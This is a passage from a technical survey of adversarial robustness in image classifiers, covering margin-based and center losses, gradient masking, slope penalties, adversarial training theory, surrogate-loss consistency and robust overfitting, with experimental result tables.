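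| Training | Clean | Tuned PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss with a better distance estimate | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss after initial cross-entropy training, with an exponential penalty on small margins | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The fourth row shows gradient masking. Nearly half of the images withstood tuned PGD, but almost none withstood AutoAttack. If Brooks and colleagues had used only PGD, this method would have looked much better than DyART, whose results under the two attacks are nearly the same.

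A more accurate distance estimate did not help by itself. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates more accurately how the margin changes with the weights, the step that Elsayed and colleagues simplified. DyART also lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. It is closer to adversarial training than to a standard loss because it searches around each training image for a boundary point.

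Brooks and colleagues applied the large-margin loss only to the input and only to the highest-scoring wrong class, but Elsayed and colleagues got their best results by also applying it to hidden layers. The test by Brooks and colleagues therefore does not rule out that the full method moves the boundary somewhat, especially for perturbations smaller than 8/255.

### Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, wanted each class to form a tight cluster in the network's features. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so it does not determine where the features should be, and they tend to spread out as the loss falls. Pang and colleagues instead fix a centre μ for each class before training, with the centres as far apart in angle as possible, and minimise

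½‖z − μ‖²

where z is the feature vector of the image and μ is the centre of its class. The network then returns the class with the nearest centre. They argue that robust learning needs many examples close together, and that dense clusters of features provide them.

The weak point in this argument is that the clusters are dense in feature space, while the attacker changes pixels and can exploit earlier layers that turn small pixel changes into large feature changes. The formula is also less novel than it looks, because apart from the scale of the centres and any unused dimensions, it is the squared loss with equally spaced class points that Hu and colleagues later tested.

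On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-32 reached 92.7% clean accuracy with the new loss and 92.9% with cross-entropy. Under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 24.8% with the new loss and 3.6% with cross-entropy. When they replaced the carefully spaced centres with random ones, accuracy under attack fell to 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain did not depend on the spacing.

Tramèr and colleagues chose this loss as a promising representative of defences that replace cross-entropy. The network's highest score was usually near 0, while the others were near −200. These gaps give the wrong classes probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit numbers cannot represent, so an attack that uses cross-entropy has almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and moved each image's features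 directly towards the centre of each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence had not been tested against attacks adapted to it, but Pang and colleagues' original tests do include attacks that use the distance to the centres. One of these moves the features towards a target centre, and it left 26.6% of images correctly classified. Trying every wrong class for each image may explain much of the difference, since an attack that fails on an image with one target class can succeed with another.

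Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but they did not examine differential training or the large-margin loss. They conclude only that the evidence for the ideas behind the defences was too weak, not that the ideas are worthless.

### A penalty on the slope

One loss computed on unperturbed images did produce classifiers that were robust to AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues formed it by adding a penalty to cross-entropy, proportional to the sum of the absolute slopes of the cross-entropy with respect to each pixel. Hein and Andriushchenko had proposed a related penalty in 2017, but earlier versions were far less robust than adversarial training on ImageNet.

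The penalty differs between some classifiers that have the same cross-entropy. For example, f(x) = x and g have the same cross-entropy, but at x = 1 the loss is 100 times as steep for g.

The experiment compared three ways of training a pretrained Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent, using AutoAttack to generate the perturbed images.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
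| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

Against perturbations of size 4/255, the slope penalty achieved more than 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with about 60% of the computation and no training on perturbed images. It lowered clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training did. Under a 100-step PGD attack with larger perturbations, up to 32/255, its accuracy stayed within 10 points of adversarial training's.

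A low slope at the training images is not always enough for robustness, because h also has zero penalty. A ReLU network can change slope as abruptly as h does, whereas a network with smooth activation functions changes slope more gradually.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the role of the activation function by replacing the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no corner. With the slope penalty, the GELU network was about as accurate as an adversarially trained one, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The ReLU network could not fit the same objective properly. Its clean accuracy fell sharply, and its robust accuracy barely rose.

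## Training against perturbed inputs as a change of loss

The slope penalty depends only on the gradient at each training image. Adversarial training looks at the whole neighbourhood of each image instead. It replaces the standard loss ℓ(y·f(x)) with the adversarial loss

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y·f(x + δ))

where ε is the largest permitted perturbation in the chosen norm. With ε = 0 this is the standard loss again.

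The classifiers f(x) = x, g and h from earlier have the same outputs at the training points 1 and −1, so a standard loss is the same for all three. With ε = 0.1, the worst permitted input for the positive point is 0.9, where f outputs 0.9 but g and h output −1. The adversarial logistic loss at this point is 0.34 for f and 1.31 for g and h.

For a neural network nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so training usually approximates it with a few steps of PGD on each image before each weight update. That search can fail, as it does for h. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) report an extreme case on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They trained a ResNet-18 on perturbations of 8/255 from the single-step fast gradient sign method. By the end of training, it classified 94.22% of test images correctly under that attack, more than the 75.43% it got right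 without an attack. Under APGD, the automatically tuned version of PGD, its accuracy was 0%. The network had apparently learned to mask its gradients instead of moving the boundary.

### The exact loss for a linear classifier

A linear classifier needs no search, because the worst perturbation lowers its score margin s by ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. For any loss that falls as the score margin rises, the adversarial loss is therefore

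ℓ(s − ε‖w‖*)

For l2 perturbations of size up to ε, a point at distance d from the boundary of a classifier with weights of size R has a worst-case logistic loss of log(1 + exp(−R·(d − ε))). The standard loss has d in place of d − ε. The squared loss is an exception to this pattern, because an attacker can also raise it by making the score too large.

With this change, scaling up the weights no longer drives the loss to zero for every boundary that classifies the training data perfectly. The loss still goes to zero if d is greater than ε, but it grows if d is less than ε. The table uses the training points (2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1) again, now with ε = 0.5.

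| Weights | Input margin | Standard logistic loss | Adversarial logistic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.201 |
| (0, 100) | 0.1 | 0.000045 | 40 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.913 |
| (100, 0) | 2 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 10⁻⁶⁵ |

Scaling the weights of the horizontal boundary cannot bring its adversarial loss below 0.693, the loss of a classifier with zero weights. However, adversarial loss only distinguishes distances up to ε. All boundaries more than ε from every training point can reach zero loss, so the loss still does not favor one of them over another.

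If ε is larger than the best possible margin, no boundary can bring the loss on perturbed inputs to zero. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that the exponential loss then has a single best set of weights, which is finite in size. Standard training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights gives the same result. With ε = 2.1 in the example above, the best weights are zero, and the classifier learns nothing.

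### The same limit, reached sooner

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the adversarial loss approaches the maximum l2 margin when the l2 perturbations are smaller than that margin. Standard training approaches the same limit, so adversarial training only speeds up convergence here.

With perturbed inputs, the nearest points' contribution to the gradient shrinks like exp(−R·(γ − ε)) instead of exp(−R·γ), where R is the norm of the weights, γ is the largest achievable margin and ε is the perturbation size. The norm therefore grows roughly like (ln t)/(γ − ε) after t steps. The part of the weights outside the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so the weights align more closely with that direction as they grow.

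In the earlier example with 1,000 points on one side and one on the other, the best margin was 0.1. Standard training reached 46% of that margin after a million steps and 69% after 100 million. Training against perturbations of size ε = 0.09 reached about 83% and 95% after the same numbers of steps.

A fixed ε speeds up convergence only by a constant factor, so the error in direction still shrinks like 1/ln t. Li and colleagues get a much better rate by setting ε according to the planned number of steps T, so that it approaches the best margin as T grows. The error then shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This requires knowing the best margin in advance, and even a slight overestimate gives the problem a finite solution.

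They also trained small networks to tell 2s from 9s in MNIST. Adversarial training reduced the loss on clean training images faster than standard training did, although the advantage shrank as the networks got wider.

### What the optimiser still decides

When the perturbations use another norm, the limit is a compromise. For l-infinity perturbations, gradient descent approaches the weights with the smallest l2 norm that give every training point a score margin of at least 1 under the worst perturbation. This is equivalent to minimising

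‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁

subject to ordinary score margins of at least 1, where λ grows with ε. The first term comes from the optimiser and the second from the attacker. Li and colleagues proved this for gradient descent, with a guaranteed rate of only about 1/ln t. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* extends the result to steepest descent in other norms, using infinitely small steps.

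The compromise is easy to calculate for the earlier dataset x = y·(1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. Gradient descent gives each feature a weight proportional to its size minus ε, or zero if that is negative. With ε = 0.05, the weights are proportional to (0.95, 0.05, …, 0.05), and once ε reaches 0.1, the weak features get zero weight. The table gives the resulting l-infinity input margin for three algorithms.

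| Algorithm | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.09 | ε between 0.1 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Sign gradient descent | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |

Every entry is at least ε, as the adversarial loss requires, and the optimiser's implicit bias determines how far it exceeds ε. Sign gradient descent keeps equal weights on all 101 features until ε passes 0.1, because that solution already withstands the perturbations used in training. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* proves that the differences between optimisers always disappear when ε equals the largest margin the data allow.

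The paper mainly studies robustness on new data. In its simulations with linear classifiers, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well after standard training on data in which every feature mattered. After adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent than for gradient descent.

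However, matching the optimiser to the attack is not always best. If many features determine the label but each example contains only a few of them, the paper's bounds are better for a small l2 norm, even against l-infinity perturbations. If only k of d features matter and each example also contains about k features, the bounds are better for a small l1 norm, because the robustness penalty for the l2 solution is about √(d/k) times as large, or about 11 times for k = 4 and d = 512.

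In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained to tell 2s from 7s with ε = 0.2, sign gradient descent beat gradient descent by 4.11 percentage points in robust test accuracy, even though both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks.

For homogeneous networks, *The Price of Implicit Bias* draws on a theorem by Lyu and Zhu. If the adversarial loss goes to zero and scaling all the weights together does not change the worst perturbations, gradient flow leads to a KKT point of a modified parameter-space margin problem, in which the weights must give every training point a score margin of at least 1 under every permitted perturbation.

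This constraint can exclude the fragile solutions that standard training finds. In the earlier example with orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, the two-neuron network had small weights but a boundary at distance 1, so with l2 perturbations of size 10 it violates the constraint at any scale. The network with offsets of −1 withstands perturbations of up to 50, so it can still satisfy the constraint. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, so it does not guarantee that training finds such a network.

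### A higher loss without a mistake

With two classes, the perturbation that raises cross-entropy the most is also the one most likely to change the label, because both depend on a single score. With more classes, the two can differ. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two outputs that an attacker might be able to produce. For ten classes, where the first is correct, they could be these probabilities:

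| Output | Correct class | Second class | Each of the other eight | Cross-entropy | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbed input that the network still classifies correctly and miss one that it misclassifies. A ten-class network can be right with a cross-entropy as high as ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and wrong with one as low as ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With 1,000 classes, the upper figure rises to 6.91.

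The mismatch disappears if training succeeds completely. If the true maximum of the cross-entropy over all permitted perturbations of an image is below ln 2, the correct class has a probability above one half under every one of them, so no adversarial example exists. Adversarially trained networks are far from meeting this condition on test images.

Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the network different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the maximisation is exact, this finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The network still minimises cross-entropy, but on the inputs perturbed this way.

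The method works well as an attack. Its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks available in 2023. Using it to train networks made little difference to the best robustness they reached during training, so the choice of attack objective probably explains only a small part of why adversarially trained networks fail.

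### Consistency under perturbation

A training loss that substitutes for the 0-1 loss is consistent if any sequence of classifiers that approaches the lowest possible average loss also approaches the lowest possible error rate. The logistic and hinge losses are both consistent for standard classification. But Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex function of the score margin is consistent for every distribution once an attacker can perturb the inputs.

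The problem occurs at inputs where the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. The average logistic loss at such an input is lowest when the score is zero, where it is 0.6931. Suppose a classifier's score varies between −0.001 and 0.001 in the neighbourhood of this input. Its adversarial loss is 0.6936, almost the minimum. But whichever label is correct, an attacker can find a nearby point where the score has the wrong sign, so the error rate under attack is 100%. A classifier that returned +1 throughout the neighbourhood would be wrong only half of the time.

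A suitable loss has to penalize scores near zero. One example from Meunier and colleagues is 1/(1 + exp(s − τ)), with τ above zero. For τ = 1, a score of zero gives a loss of 0.73 whichever label is correct, whereas a large positive or negative score gives a loss of about 0.5 averaged over the two labels. They proved that this loss is calibrated, a condition on individual inputs that is necessary for consistency but may not be sufficient. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) then identified exactly which losses are consistent for all distributions under perturbation, and there are far fewer than in standard classification.

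In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), Awasthi, Frank and colleagues found that the adversarial versions of convex losses are not calibrated when classifiers are restricted to certain families, such as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also proved that no continuous loss is consistent without some assumption about the data. Meunier and colleagues object to the definition of error used in such results, which counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Under that definition, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because a score of zero minimizes the expected loss when an input's two labels are equally likely.

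These failures probably do not explain why image classifiers are fragile. Meunier and colleagues also proved that if some classifier makes no errors under perturbations of size ε, every loss that is calibrated for standard classification, including the logistic loss, is consistent under those perturbations. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between classes suggest that image datasets meet this condition at the usual perturbation sizes.

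Even when classes overlap, consistency may rarely fail. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites a result by Frank that, for data with a smooth spread of inputs (formally, an absolutely continuous distribution), an adversarial loss is consistent as long as the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. Consistency concerns exact minimisation with unlimited data, so it does not guarantee that a network trained on 50,000 images will be robust on new ones.

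### The lowest adversarial loss any classifier can reach

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) calculates how low the adversarial loss can go on a given set of examples. It extends earlier work on the 0-1 loss to cross-entropy, the squared loss and a family of power-type losses.

With cross-entropy, the adversarial loss on example i is −ln ψᵢ, where ψᵢ is the lowest probability the classifier assigns to the correct label under any permitted perturbation. If an input lies within ε of several examples, each from a different class, their ψ's sum to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that input sum to 1. The lowest possible adversarial loss is the smallest average of −ln ψᵢ that satisfies all such constraints.

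For example, suppose one point of class A is close enough to three points of class B for an attacker to confuse it with each of them. The best solution for cross-entropy gives the A point ψ = 0.25 and the B points ψ = 0.75, for an average loss of 0.56. The best solution for the 0-1 loss gives the A point ψ = 0 and the B points ψ = 1, for an error rate of 0.25. This error rate is also a lower bound for cross-entropy, but a much looser one than 0.56.

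The researchers computed these bounds for 60 synthetic points and for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. As expected, the bounds for cross-entropy were higher than those for the 0-1 loss. If no two examples from different classes are within 2ε of each other, every ψ can be 1 and the bound is zero. The CIFAR-10 training set meets this condition at the usual l-infinity perturbation size, so the bound does not rule out a perfect score on those images.

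### Accuracy and overfitting in practice

Results on test images are much worse. In 2023, the best CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues tested had 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 25 percentage points below the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained Swin Transformer described earlier had 56.12% accuracy at the smaller perturbation size of 4/255.

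Gains in robustness up to 2024 took a lot of data and computation. According to *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, progress had stalled by then except where researchers added extreme amounts of synthetic training data. Larger networks also help. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, a network with 70 layers was 3.4 points more robust than a narrower one with 28 layers from the same research group. Each weight update also takes more computation, since ten steps of PGD require ten gradient computations before the one that changes the weights. Searching all nine wrong classes separately raises those ten computations to 90.

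TRADES (Zhang et al., 2019) is a widely used variant that splits the loss into two parts. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the largest change a permitted perturbation can make to the network's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second part does not use the label, so it pushes the boundary away from an image even if the network has classified that image wrongly. A weight on the second part controls how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

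The table compares three methods that Robey and colleagues tested with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each method used ten-step attacks of size 8/255 during training. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the network that did best on separate validation images, and clean accuracy is reported for that version.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, best checkpoint (%) | PGD, end of training (%) | APGD, best checkpoint (%) | APGD, end of training (%) |
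| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 47.85 | 42.31 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| Separate search for each wrong class | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

The best checkpoints have nearly equal robust accuracy under APGD. With the first two methods, further training raises robust accuracy on training images but lowers it on test images, a pattern called robust overfitting. Its size in this experiment is uncertain, because the first network lost 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet the final network answered more images correctly under APGD than under PGD.

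Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to attacks that maximise cross-entropy instead of error, since their method almost eliminated it. But sign gradient descent also avoided it in the MNIST experiment described above, without changing the attack's objective. The objective is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest that the labels are the cause. Some features, such as the wheels on cars and trucks, belong to more than one class. Wheels help a network under attack tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Standard labels put all the probability on one class, so once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels.

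To test this, they measured how much the network used the same features for different classes when classifying perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, this sharing increased until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200, then both declined. Overfitting was also worse with larger perturbations, as their explanation predicts. These results are correlations, so the decline in sharing could be a side effect of memorising the training images.

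Soft labels, which spread some probability over related classes, provide further evidence. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% when the labels came partly from another network's output probabilities. In their own experiment with such labels, the best and final checkpoints shared features to a similar degree.
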